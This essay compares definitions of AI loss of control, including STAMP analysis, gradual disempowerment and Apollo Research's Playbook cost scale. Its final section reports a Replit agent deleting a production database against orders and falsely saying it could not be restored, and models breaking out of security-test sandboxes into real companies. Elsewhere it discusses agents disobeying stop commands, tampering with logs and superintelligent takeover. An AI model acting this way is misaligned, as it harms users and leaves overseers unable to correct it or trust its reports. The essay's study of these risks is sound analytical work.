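The BSI describes a case from 2013 that probably began without any attacker. A gas network operator in southern Germany was putting equipment into service when one of its control commands apparently reached the computers that manage Austria's electricity grid. Some components could not handle the message and kept sending it in an endless loop. The flood of messages disrupted the control systems, and operators could keep the grid stable only with great effort. The messages also overflowed the logs, so investigators could not establish the cause conclusively. If the BSI's explanation is right, the operators lost some of their control over the grid without anyone else gaining it.

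## Definitions that start from what control is

A pilot controls an aircraft's path, and a reactor operator controls a chain reaction. Warnings about AI are often less clear about what people control before they lose control. Chin and colleagues argue that AI far below superintelligence can cause a loss of control. They complain that even writers who discuss the subject at length "do not first establish what control is", and they fear that researchers are trying to solve an undefined problem.

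The complaint is partly unfair, because the 2025 International AI Safety Report and the 2026 Singapore Consensus both define control. But both define it as control of an AI system, and Chin and colleagues object to that focus too, because people want to control AI largely for the sake of other things, such as a reliable supply of food. They point out that a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry.

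### Setting and achieving goals

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve those goals reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of states, that someone wants. Travelling faster than light is not plausibly attainable, and nobody can win the lottery reliably without cheating. People do not control the sunrise, even though they want it, because the sun will rise tomorrow whatever anyone does.

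What is plausible or reliable depends on context. For most of history, sending someone to the Moon was not a plausible goal. An engineer may call a machine reliable if it works 95 percent of the time, while a traveller who calls a car reliable may only mean that they expect to arrive unless something extraordinary happens.

Chin and colleagues use the word "entity" for whoever sets the goals, which can be a person, a company, humanity as a whole or even an autonomous AI agent. The entity's "system" is whatever it uses to achieve them. They write the relation between a goal g and a system s as a function:

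f(g, s) = yes, if g is plausible and s can reliably achieve it; otherwise no

An entity is in control of a particular goal if the answer is yes for at least one system available to it. It is in control without qualification if the answer is yes for every goal and system it chooses. A single foolish goal would rule out unqualified control, so control of a particular goal is the more useful notion. For example, a delivery company can be in control of getting parcels to customers on time without controlling how each driver takes a corner.

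The formula does not mention obedience. When nobody can switch off an AI system, people have lost control only if the system keeps them from achieving something they want, which may include switching it off.

The definition works badly when people adapt their goals to their circumstances. A prisoner who has given up hope of release and wants only lunch achieves that goal every day. Release is not plausibly attainable, so failing to achieve it does not count against the prisoner's control. Chin and colleagues could answer that the prisoner can no longer set goals in most areas of life, which they treat as a partial loss of control. But that answer requires comparing the prisoner's possible goals with their earlier ones or with other people's, and the definition contains no such comparison. The same difficulty would arise if AI kept humanity comfortable but powerless.

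### Four requirements and how they fail

An entity has to meet four requirements to be in control, and it loses some control if it fails any of them.

To have control, an agent must be able to set goals and change them. A patient in a coma can do neither. A tourist who refuses to leave the usual road to the airport despite a traffic jam misses the flight and loses a holiday that another route would have saved. AI can make goals similarly rigid. A company that has spent a fortune on an AI system built for one objective may be unable to afford to replace the system when that objective is out of date.

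The entity's system also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. The loop failed at the deciding step, because the software did not classify her as a pedestrian or correctly predict her path.

The third requirement is "requisite variety", the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's term for having enough possible responses to meet whatever disturbances occur. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks it. So does a powerful heater whose owner has capped its output to save fuel, because a response counts only if the system will actually use it.

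The payments company Klarna used an AI customer service assistant that was faster than human staff at common problems but could deal with fewer kinds of problem. In its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna cut back on hiring, service in unusual cases got much worse, and the company began to recruit people again.

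Finally, the goals of a system's parts have to be aligned closely enough with the goals of the whole. If a delivery company pays a bonus for each parcel scanned at the customer's address, a driver can scan the parcels and keep them. Two booksellers on Amazon used software that set each one's price based on the other's, and the price of one book rose above $23 million, so neither could sell it. Each program may have been working as its owner had set it up.

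The requirements overlap. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal did not work properly in the cold, which was a lack of variety. The accident was also a failure of alignment, because NASA's goal of launching on schedule conflicted with its goal of launching safely. Chin and colleagues accept both descriptions because each suggests a different way to prevent another accident.

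### Losing control when no AI gains it

An AI system can undermine any of these requirements without being cleverer than people. It can reduce the responses available to people or increase the disturbances they have to deal with.

Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials by Grace Liu and colleagues that illustrate the loss of responses. Some participants worked on problems with an AI assistant until the researchers took it away without warning. In the trial on fractions, these participants solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had the assistant. The assistant had not resisted or deceived anyone. But people who can get the assistant back have lost little, and Chin and colleagues agree that giving up a skill can be harmless if people gain better ones. For example, few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but people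 with matches do not need that skill.

AI makes evidence easy to forge, while checking it still takes a lot of work, so a court could receive more forgeries than it can examine. The court would then lose control over whether its verdicts are sound, although no AI system would be running it. Nobody else need gain the control that the court loses, whereas security specialists would expect it to pass to an attacker. Several organisations can also lose control at once, for instance if they all rely on the same AI provider and its service fails.

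Chin and colleagues fit the familiar takeover scenario into the same scheme. A very powerful AI, they argue, would cause such varied disturbances that no human system could respond to them all. They therefore treat superintelligence as the extreme end of a scale that begins with ordinary software. Someone who uses "loss of control" only for losing control of the AI itself will not accept this. On that view, the court has lost control of its caseload, but the AI that forged the evidence is still under human control.

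### Safety as a control problem

Safety engineers have a related account in STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident model by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. In STAMP, a system is safe as long as it operates within limits called safety constraints. Someone who is supposed to control a system has lost control of it when it leaves those limits. Chin and colleagues allow any goal, whereas STAMP is about avoiding outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as deaths or leaks of sensitive information.

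Barrett and colleagues apply their method to a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chats and flag possible bomb threats. Suppose one of the agency's safety constraints is that every credible threat must reach a human analyst within ten minutes.

The staff who supervise the agent are the controller. They have rules for deciding when to intervene (the control algorithm, in STAMP's terms) and beliefs about how the agent works (the process model). They intervene through an actuator, such as a stop command or a change to the agent's instructions. This affects the controlled process, which is the monitoring system with the agent in it. A sensor, such as a log of flagged messages, shows them the result, and the loop begins again.

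Analysts then look for four kinds of unsafe control action, meaning something the controller does or fails to do that can lead to harm. In this example they could look like this:

| Unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act when necessary | The agent misses threats written in slang, and staff leave it running unchanged |
| The controller acts when it should not | Staff switch the agent off because of false alarms, and nobody else reads the chats |
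| The controller acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Staff switch the agent off before the analysts replacing it have arrived |
| The action lasts for the wrong length of time | Staff pause the agent for repairs and restart it before they have finished |

Barrett and colleagues expect timing and duration to cause particular difficulty, because an AI system may act much faster than the people supervising it.

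The last step is to find out why the controller might act unsafely. Staff may leave the agent running because the log is incomplete, or because they wrongly believe the agent understands slang. They may also know they should switch it off but not dare to, because the agency has become too dependent on it. If control is an ability, these staff still have it, but in STAMP they lose control once a threat fails to reach an analyst in time. STAMP therefore covers many cases of passive loss of control.

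Disobedience fits the four kinds less well. Barrett and colleagues give an example in which an AI system with unintended goals obeys a kill switch only when this does not interfere with those goals. They classify this as a control action that the controller did not provide, or provided for the wrong duration, and trace it to the controller's mistaken beliefs about the AI. It is odd to classify an AI's disobedience by what its operators did, although an order that the AI ignores may have the same effect as one that nobody gave.

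An AI agent could also disobey to keep a system safe. Suppose staff order the agent to stop during a real bomb threat, but it carries on and alerts an analyst in time. Under the EU's Code of Practice, this is probably a loss of control, because humans could not reliably shut the model down. By STAMP's test it is not, because the system stayed within its safety constraint. Barrett and colleagues nevertheless include this kind of refusal among the scenarios that can lead to loss of control. This is consistent only if obeying a stop command is itself a safety constraint, or if they mean that such a refusal could cause harm on another occasion.

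### How control wears away

Controls often deteriorate long before an accident. Barrett and colleagues follow Leveson in describing how organisations become complacent when nothing goes wrong, and how operators' beliefs about a system go out of date. They call this process degradation and use "loss of control" only for the event in which the system fails. The aviation researchers Kwatny, Dongmo and colleagues would put the loss earlier, at the moment an aircraft leaves its "safe set".

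An essay named after Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* describes loss of control more as an unfolding process than as a single moment. Its author, who modelled such risks for the UK government's AI institute in 2024, argues that AI differs from other technologies because it can act on the people and institutions that supervise it. An agent could tamper with the logs its operators rely on, or copy itself to computers that the logs do not cover. Unlike a reactor core, AI systems could also influence courts, regulators and public debate. Each such step makes the next one harder to notice or correct.

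Barrett and colleagues admit that their analysis covers only a simple case, in which people supervise a system containing AI during operation. They have not yet fully dealt with groups of AI agents, AI that improves itself, or systems that have no single controller. They did not compare STAMP with other methods, do not claim that theirs is the best, and warn that no method can guarantee finding every hazard. It is an open question whether STAMP would work for a superintelligence. If nobody could control such a system, designers might at least learn from modelling its control structure that they should not build it.

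### Predicting or steering a system

In 2020 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguished four types of control over AI, which Uuk and colleagues summarise. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to clear their calendar for Friday.

- Under explicit control, the agent follows the order literally and deletes everything, including a reminder to take medicine.
- Under implicit control, it uses common sense and cancels the meetings but keeps the reminder.
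- Under what Yampolskiy calls aligned control and Uuk and colleagues call intention-based control, it works out that the user wants time to finish a report, and moves the meetings to the following week.
- Under delegated control, it clears the day without any order, because it believes the user would approve.

Yampolskiy considers explicit control unsafe because literal obedience can do damage, and sometimes impossible because no system can fully obey the order "Disobey me". Complete delegation leads to loss of control because the system pursues goals without human direction. The two types in between require developers to compromise. A system that is freer to interpret orders is less likely to carry out a harmful one, but its behavior is harder to predict.

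Uuk and colleagues define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control, in which developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" the system's behaviour. This definition depends only on whether the developers have control, so it includes a stolen model even if the thieves can steer it, a case that the International AI Safety Report's definition excludes.

The word "predict" could make the definition very broad. The developer of a strong chess program usually cannot predict its next move, but can predict that it will follow the rules and can stop it at any time. Hardly anyone would call this a loss of control. The definition makes more sense if developers only have to predict whether a system will stay within acceptable limits, which brings it close to STAMP.

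Uuk and colleagues exclude explicit and delegated control because these raise separate safety problems. This leaves out complete delegation, the one type that Yampolskiy equates with losing control. Their review of the evidence is narrower than their definition, because it rates only the power-seeking kind of loss of control as "weakly plausible", based on systems available up to mid-2025.

They also separate control from alignment. Developers can control a system that robustly pursues the goals they intend, but strong enough safeguards may let them control a misaligned one too. Chin and colleagues do require alignment, but only in the weaker sense that a part's actions must serve the goal of the whole. A driver who would like to steal the parcels but delivers them for fear of losing the job is aligned with the company in this sense.

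### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors described "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence little by little because incentives lead the economy, culture and the state away from what people want. People become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", in a phrase that Chin and colleagues quote. For example, a government that depends on taxes from human workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI companies paid nearly all the taxes, that reason would weaken, even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

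Kulveit and his co-authors describe humanity losing influence over its own institutions, which might happen without any model disobeying. According to Chin and colleagues, they do not explicitly present this as "AI loss of control", but Chin's and Barrett's groups both discuss it under that heading.

The idea fits Chin and colleagues' definition better than it fits STAMP. Humanity has no central authority and no explicit list of goals, and Barrett and colleagues have not yet extended their method to systems without a single controller. But humanity sometimes behaves as though it had a control loop. Scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. Disempowerment could weaken such responses through a long series of decisions to hand tasks to AI, each sensible by itself.

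It is hard to say when ordinary influence becomes disempowerment. In a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, switching on the algorithmic feed shifted people's political attitudes, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. This suggests that switching a technology off may not undo its influence. The result alone does not show that society is losing control of its goals, since newspaper owners have influenced their readers too.

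### Whether the broad sense still marks a danger

Chin and colleagues say that loss of control happens all the time, such as when people miss trains, companies damage goods or governments lose elections. If the phrase covers events this ordinary, people can no longer use it to warn of anything unusual.

Their answer is to ask who has lost control, of which goal, and whether they can regain it. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York alive. The crew would have lost control of the ship without the passengers losing control of their most important goal.

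Chin and colleagues compare this with Lyapunov stability, a mathematical idea about what happens to a system after a disturbance. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged, while one on top of an upturned bowl rolls away. People and institutions recover from most everyday failures, as the first marble does, but the dangerous failures grow until they destroy the person or institution, or its ability to set new goals and start again.

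This answer identifies a special danger but no longer makes it part of the definition. The International AI Safety Report uses recoverability to decide whether something is a loss of control, whereas here it is used to grade losses. That is useful for someone looking for weaknesses in a hospital or a government, since small failures show where large ones may begin. It would be a poor basis for a reporting law, because companies would have to report even minor failures, including every late delivery.

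The answer also leaves open why AI deserves particular concern, since wars and epidemics can overwhelm institutions too. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the best reason, which is that an AI system can deliberately interfere with the institutions people would use to recover.

### Whether people ever had control, and whether they should

The computer scientist Edward A. Lee doubts that people control technology in the first place. In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), Lee argues that technology results from a Darwinian process in which humans supply the mutations. Technologies that spread survive, and they change the people who later modify them. In *Are We In Control?* (2024), Lee adds that even if every deliberate design decision were ethical, this would give little assurance about the outcome.

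Chin and colleagues summarise the objection as a claim that people cannot lose what they never had. Lee did suggest in Rorotoko's *The Coevolution* (2020) that humans may have "never really had control". The 2021 essay makes the weaker claim that they have "much less control than we think". This is easier to defend but does not support the objection, because people can still lose the little control they have. Lee's argument is also about the direction of technology as a whole. People can lose control of a particular machine even if nobody ever controlled how that kind of machine evolved, as when a car's brakes fail.

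Social theorists raise a similar objection, arguing that outsiders can disturb a complex system but not command it. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who can shape a system's conditions and reliably get the desired result is in control by their definition. For example, a shepherd with a dog controls the flock without directing each sheep.

In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) questions whether losing control is always bad. He points out that people admire self-control but condemn a slaveholder's control over a slave. Wanting complete control over humanoid robots might be wrong because of what it represents, while controlling an AI that works as an extension of oneself could be a form of self-control. Nyholm therefore asks when complete control over AI is unambiguously good. Barrett and colleagues cite a writer who takes nearly the opposite view, treating loss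 of control of an AI as a psychological harm in itself.

Nyholm's argument is a reason not to use "loss of control" as another word for disaster, though it does not show that any definition of the phrase is wrong. Chin and colleagues can accept this, because in their account people can be in control while pursuing bad goals. They give the example of rulers who use AI to gain control at their citizens' expense. If the AI systems began to refuse the rulers' orders, the rulers would lose control and the citizens might regain some.

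## The Loss of Control Playbook and its three degrees

Charlotte Stix, Annika Hallensleben, Alejandro Ortega and Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *The Loss of Control Playbook* in November 2025. Chin and colleagues grade losses of control by whether people can recover from them, while the *Playbook* grades them mainly by how much damage they do. Its three degrees are Deviation, which is easy to contain; Bounded loss of control, which is difficult and possibly very expensive to contain; and Strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as an event can be.

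Stix and colleagues wrote for officials who have to act on loss of control without an agreed definition. They worried that officials would raise false alarms about minor failures and miss early signs of serious ones, and that people would dismiss the subject as speculation. In a summary on Apollo's website, they add that each degree calls for different legal duties and responses. A government that treats them all alike may overreact to small failures and still be unprepared for a crisis.

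### From definitions to scenarios

The Playbook begins by comparing definitions. The AI definitions differ on capability, recovery and what people lose. Some refer to control, while METR refers to AI systems that operate beyond human oversight. An agent that nobody was watching would fit METR's wording even if its owner could stop it at any time.

Other industries don't agree on what loss of control means either. In the car industry, it can mean that a vehicle leaves the driver's intended path, and in the pharmaceutical industry, that a latent infection spreads unchecked. American defence documents use the phrase for stolen information, accidents in air combat and interference with command, among other things. Stix and colleagues concluded that these meanings were of limited use for AI.

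The Loss of Control Playbook then concentrated on the 2025 International AI Safety Report and the EU's Code of Practice, whose definitions had gone through the widest consultation. These two also disagreed, so the Playbook turned to the scenarios that researchers describe when they write about the dangers of advanced AI.

The Loss of Control Playbook reviews 130 works from universities, think tanks and governments, and keeps only passages that explain how an outcome comes about, either as a story or as a detailed argument. One is a story by Kalra and Boudreaux in which American utilities hand much of the electricity grid to AI systems that turn out to be pursuing the wrong target. Another is an argument by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who reasons from five premises that AI will probably cause human extinction by 2100.

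The passage also had to describe a loss of control. Most of the works never use the phrase, so Stix and colleagues judged each scenario by the definitions in the Code of Practice, the 2025 International AI Safety Report, the 2025 Singapore Consensus and Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Risk Evaluation Act. A scenario had to meet only one of the four definitions, and 40 did. This test is only as strict as the broadest of the four, which is probably the bill's.

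Finally, the outcome had to be concrete enough for Stix and colleagues to estimate its economic cost. Only 12 of the 40 scenarios passed, and they come from eight works. Critch and Russell supplied three, and so did Kalra and Boudreaux. Two of Critch and Russell's three are the best and worst endings of the same story about the "production web" of automated businesses.

### Severity, persistence and cost

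Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the event's "harm trajectory". This includes both how hard it is to keep the AI from doing further harm and how hard it is to stop the harmful process it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, without having to stand the fallen ones up again.

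Persistence differs from recoverability. Suppose an AI system releases a virus and engineers switch the system off the same afternoon. They have regained control of the AI, but the event remains persistent as long as nobody can stop the virus.

Stix and colleagues use economic cost as a measure of both. An event that harms more people usually costs more, and so does one that takes longer to stop. They cite research that links longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions to greater economic damage. Since the costs of their scenarios range from billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, they convert them to a logarithmic score:

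score = 100 × log10(cost in dollars) ÷ log10(5.5 × 10^14)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, slightly more than their estimate for human extinction, scores 100. The upper limit of Deviation, $1.4 billion, scores 62 (100 × 9.146 ÷ 14.740), and a $30 billion scenario scores 71. Each tenfold increase in cost adds just under seven points.

| Outcome | Basis of the estimate | Cost | Score |
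|---|---|---|---|
| An AI steals money to bribe people into approving its work | The story mentions "billions of dollars" | $3 billion | 64 |
| An email assistant makes people anxious | Medical costs of extra anxiety disorders in the United States | $6.3 billion a year | 66 |
| AI systems cause long blackouts | 5 to 15 percent of EU and US electricity demand unmet for three months | $2.3 trillion | 84 |
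| A military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and sets off a conflict | Forecasts of the trade lost in a war over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| A cybersecurity AI paralyses the United States | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 |
| Humanity shuts down the production web | The first three years of the Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
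| An AI releases a highly lethal virus | Deaths of 25 to 35 percent of humanity, at $50,000 each | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | The average of total world wealth and an estimate from the value of human lives | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

A footnote in the Playbook gives $30 billion as the lowest cost on the graph, but the appendix gives much lower costs for the theft and the email assistant. Both costs are still above $1.4 billion, so the discrepancy does not affect their class.

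The estimates are very rough. Hurricane Maria did damage equal to 87 percent of Puerto Rico's annual output, so Stix and colleagues took the same share of American output, $25.4 trillion, as the upper limit for the cybersecurity AI. Their lower limit, based on Hurricane Sandy, is $1.28 trillion. The upper limit is about twenty times the lower, but it scores 91 and the lower scores 82, both well inside the Bounded class. The logarithmic scale makes the classes fairly resistant to errors in the estimates, but it also makes enormous differences at the top look small. A virus that kills about 30 percent of humanity scores only four points less than extinction.

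### The two boundaries

The $1.4 billion limit is based on the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2011). For that assessment, the U.S. Department of Homeland Security worked with other agencies and the intelligence services to list the natural disasters, accidents and attacks that could become national-level events, and set a minimum size for each. A cyberattack on data counted if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues chose this figure, the highest of the economic thresholds, and adjusted it for inflation. They used an American standard because most of the literature assumes that scenarios take place in the United States.

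The boundary between Bounded and Strict loss of control is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This threshold is defined qualitatively rather than as a sum of money.

Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded, the four extinction scenarios are Strict, and none is a Deviation. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers generally use "loss of control" to mean something above the $1.4 billion threshold, and they read the EU's definition the same way. Although they call Deviation a degree of loss of control, they conclude that it doesn't truly qualify, and the rest of the Playbook uses the term only for Bounded and Strict. They still want researchers to study Deviations, because some may be early warnings of worse events.

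### Why there are no small scenarios

The absence of small scenarios is weak evidence that "loss of control" excludes small failures. Stix and colleagues looked for works that reflect on the implications of future AI progress, and people who write such works tend to describe disasters, because a small failure seldom needs a scenario.

Most of the works never mention "loss of control", so they also cannot show how researchers use the phrase. It was Stix and colleagues who applied it to the scenarios, using four definitions. Two of these, in the Code of Practice and the Risk Evaluation Act, include small failures if read literally.

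Even the absence of Deviations depends on a guess. In Critch and Russell's story about the email assistant, people gradually become anxious about writing to each other and quick to take offence, and it takes years for everyone to notice. Stix and colleagues assume that an extra 1 percent of American adults, or 2.74 million people, develop an anxiety disorder, and that each needs $2,305 of medical care a year, for a total of $6.3 billion. If they had assumed 0.2 percent, which fits the story equally well, the annual cost would have been about $1.3 billion and the scenario would have been a Deviation.

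The threshold is also open to question. DHS used a threshold of only $100 million for hurricanes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI agent did $500 million of damage to power stations, the damage would far exceed the DHS threshold, even after adjusting for inflation, but the Playbook would class it as a Deviation.

For some other events, DHS considered deaths, injuries or illnesses a better threshold than money, but the Playbook has no equivalent. At the $50,000 per life that Stix and colleagues use for the lethal virus, an AI system would have to kill 28,000 people before the deaths alone reached the $1.4 billion threshold. A separate limit for deaths would make the threshold safer to use, although Stix and colleagues would surely not describe 20,000 deaths as "some harm or inconvenience", and a disaster of that size would have other costs as well.

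### One estimate for two axes

Stix and colleagues plot the scenarios by severity and persistence, but they use the same cost estimate for both, so every scenario lies on the diagonal. The graph therefore cannot show whether severe events also tend to be persistent.

The Loss of Control Playbook acknowledges that its scenarios rarely contain enough detail to estimate the cost of persistence separately from severity, and it considers the two roughly equivalent for these 12. It suggests that other researchers study cases in which severity and persistence differ.

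An event's degree may not match how hard the event is to contain. For example, a trading agent could destroy $100 billion of savings in ten minutes and then stop as soon as someone told it to. With a score of 75, this would be a Bounded loss of control, although Bounded events are supposed to be difficult to contain. An AI system could also spread like an old computer virus and survive every attempt to eradicate it. This would be a Deviation because it does little damage, although Deviations are supposed to be easy to contain.

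In both cases the score depends on the harm, not on how hard it is to regain control. The same is true of the email assistant, which counts as a Bounded loss of control because the estimated medical bills are high, even though its makers could presumably have withdrawn it at any time. Their mistake was never asking users how they felt. A loss of control that caused no harm would have no score, because zero has no logarithm, but Stix and colleagues consider only scenarios with bad outcomes.

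This matters less if officials use the scale for planning rather than as a definition. To decide whether an incident needs a company's engineers or a national emergency response, they mostly need to know how much damage to expect, and a rough estimate may be enough.

### Permanent loss of control without extinction

Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from the Playbook because it is too uncertain, but they do so inconsistently. Two of their four extinction scenarios, by Dung and by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, are arguments that AI could permanently disempower humanity. Dung considers extinction the most likely form of this, while Carlsmith calls it only "one salient route". The Playbook assigns both scenarios the full cost of extinction.

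The three degrees do not clearly cover a case in which AI systems make all important decisions, provide generously for everyone and can never be removed. Nobody can end this situation, so it is neither a Deviation nor a Bounded loss of control. It might be Strict, since Stix and colleagues describe existential catastrophe as the point at which humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense". But they also say that Strict events cause maximum damage or suffering, and their executive summary mentions only extinction. An economic estimate would not settle the question, because the economy might be growing.

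Disempowerment without extinction is plainly a loss of control under either edition of the International AI Safety Report. Leaving it out of a scale of loss of control is awkward, because people would be alive but have no control at all. Stix and colleagues list how to measure it among their open questions. They also acknowledge that extinction may be overrepresented in their sample because it is easier to put a figure on than most outcomes.

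Stix and colleagues call the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp" and expect later research to divide the Bounded class further. That seems necessary, since its most expensive scenario costs 40,000 times as much as its cheapest. They also note that an event can start in one class and grow into another.

Timing is also a difficulty, because people may lose control so gradually that nobody can say when it happened. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI system that accumulates resources but has not yet done any damage, and call this "suspended" loss of control. Graded on damage so far, such a system would be at the bottom of the scale, so officials would have to grade it on a forecast of what it might do.

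### Later uses of the three degrees

Researchers who use the three degrees have tended to change them. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) ask how outsiders could use public information to detect AI systems that operate outside human control. They want a graded definition because detecting a chatbot that gets round a safeguard requires different methods from detecting a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown. They consider even the chatbot's behaviour "technically" a loss of control, so they include the bottom of the scale, which Stix and colleagues exclude.

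Bollinger and colleagues treat the three classes as a scale of severity and add time as a second dimension, because some losses of control are sudden while others accumulate as people come to depend on AI and take less part in running society. They therefore include the gradual disempowerment that the Playbook excludes. They also see a similar logic in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' warning levels, which run from 0 to 5. The similarity is loose, because a warning level usually indicates how close a danger is, while the Playbook's classes indicate how bad it would be.

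Uuk and colleagues summarise the classes as combinations of high and low values. Deviation is low in severity and persistence, Bounded loss of control is high in severity but low in persistence, and Strict loss of control is high in both. This is tidier than the original, but it changes the middle class. Stix and colleagues' own example of a Bounded event is the cybersecurity AI, which resists removal and is therefore highly persistent. Under Uuk and colleagues' summary, it would seem to be Strict, even though people eventually take it offline. The summary also has no name for events with low severity and high persistence, such as an AI nuisance that nobody can eradicate.

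Others have kept to definitions without these degrees. Gruetzemacher cites the Playbook but classifies incidents by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), a September paper on AI agents, has a definition with no minimum of harm at all. An agent's run contains a loss of control if at some time t

a_t ∉ A_auth(s_t) and Δ(s_t, a_t) ≠ ∅

and no safeguard interrupts the resulting change. Here s_t is the state of the agent's surroundings, a_t is the action it takes, A_auth is the set of actions its operator has authorised, and Δ is the change that an observer could detect from outside. Forbidden intentions and blocked attempts do not count, but any unauthorised action that changes something does.

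The definition in *The Missing Boundary* and the Playbook can lead to opposite conclusions. An agent that edits one file it should have left alone meets the definition, but in the Playbook the edit is at most a Deviation. The email assistant case is a Bounded loss of control in the Playbook, but it does not meet the definition in *The Missing Boundary* if the assistant wrote only the emails its users authorised.

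Apollo Research's later publications have not always used the degrees either. *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes loss of control in a single sentence, as people ceasing to control an AI system and its effects. The paper is about AI that helps develop other AI and might pass its own misalignment on to its successors.

The Playbook recommends restricting an AI system's affordances, meaning the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and its permissions, meaning what it may do with them. Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) build on this advice in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, where they propose a way to decide which restrictions to impose first. They would give an AI system test questions from its intended job, look at which ones it gets wrong, and withdraw the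 permissions it would need to act on the wrong answers but not the right ones.

Matteo Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an AI system at an intelligence agency that summarises notes from a top secret briefing for an analyst with only a secret clearance. Some lines have no classification mark, and the AI may reveal top secret information if it handles them wrongly. They treat this as a loss of control threat, although a single leaked summary would rarely do $1.4 billion of damage and Pistillo himself helped to write the Playbook.

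## The same events judged by each definition

All the main definitions count a superintelligence that permanently seizes power as a loss of control, and nearly all count an AI that paralyses a country and resists removal. They disagree about smaller failures and slow decline. The five cases below, two real and three hypothetical, show these disagreements.

### Five cases

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database, the live data behind a working service, although the customer had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data. Stix and colleagues use the deletion as an example of people failing to direct an AI system that is already on the market. They also mention OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option.

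In 2026, models from Anthropic, Google and Meta entered the systems of real organisations during security tests that involved the testing firm Irregular. In Anthropic's tests, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's network. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, one fictional company's name unintentionally matched a real web domain.

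Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. One model copied login details and several hundred rows of data from a real company. Another published harmful code, which ran on 15 outside systems before an automatic check removed it about an hour later. A third broke into a company's application, concluded that the target was real and stopped. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

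Meta and Google have published less. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into one outside service. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and stopped once it identified the companies as real.

"CyberChain Reaction", a scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, describes a cybersecurity AI that locks administrators out in pursuit of perfect security. Every sector relies on the AI by 2027, and the lockouts begin in 2028. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI persists in firmware and backups, and the few available staff cannot reach their records. The United States turns to foreign aid.

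In gradual disempowerment, humanity loses influence over its economy, culture and governments through many small decisions to rely on AI. To keep this case separate from the others, we assume that every AI system obeys its owner.

In the last case, a superintelligence takes power from every government and keeps it permanently. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) summarises two well-known arguments that this could happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such an AI would pursue its own goals regardless of human welfare, because intelligence does not imply benevolence. Nick Bostrom argues that it could outsmart any attempt to contain it, so people would have to solve the problem of control before building it.

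### What people called the test incidents

In July Anthropic blamed mainly the test, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Its July report does not use the phrase "loss of control". In September the company revised this view and judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a task. But they had pursued no goal beyond the exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight.

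Meta's spokesman blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta does treat loss of control as a separate category from cybersecurity in its safety report on the earlier Muse Spark model. Google did not consider its incidents misalignment and saw no need to disclose them, according to *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026).

Public authorities used different terms. The European Commission's scientific panel met in October to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models", probably including Anthropic's. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) treated the problem as one of containment and called for federal testing standards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a separate incident, in the institute's own tests in July, as "sustained, unsanctioned action".

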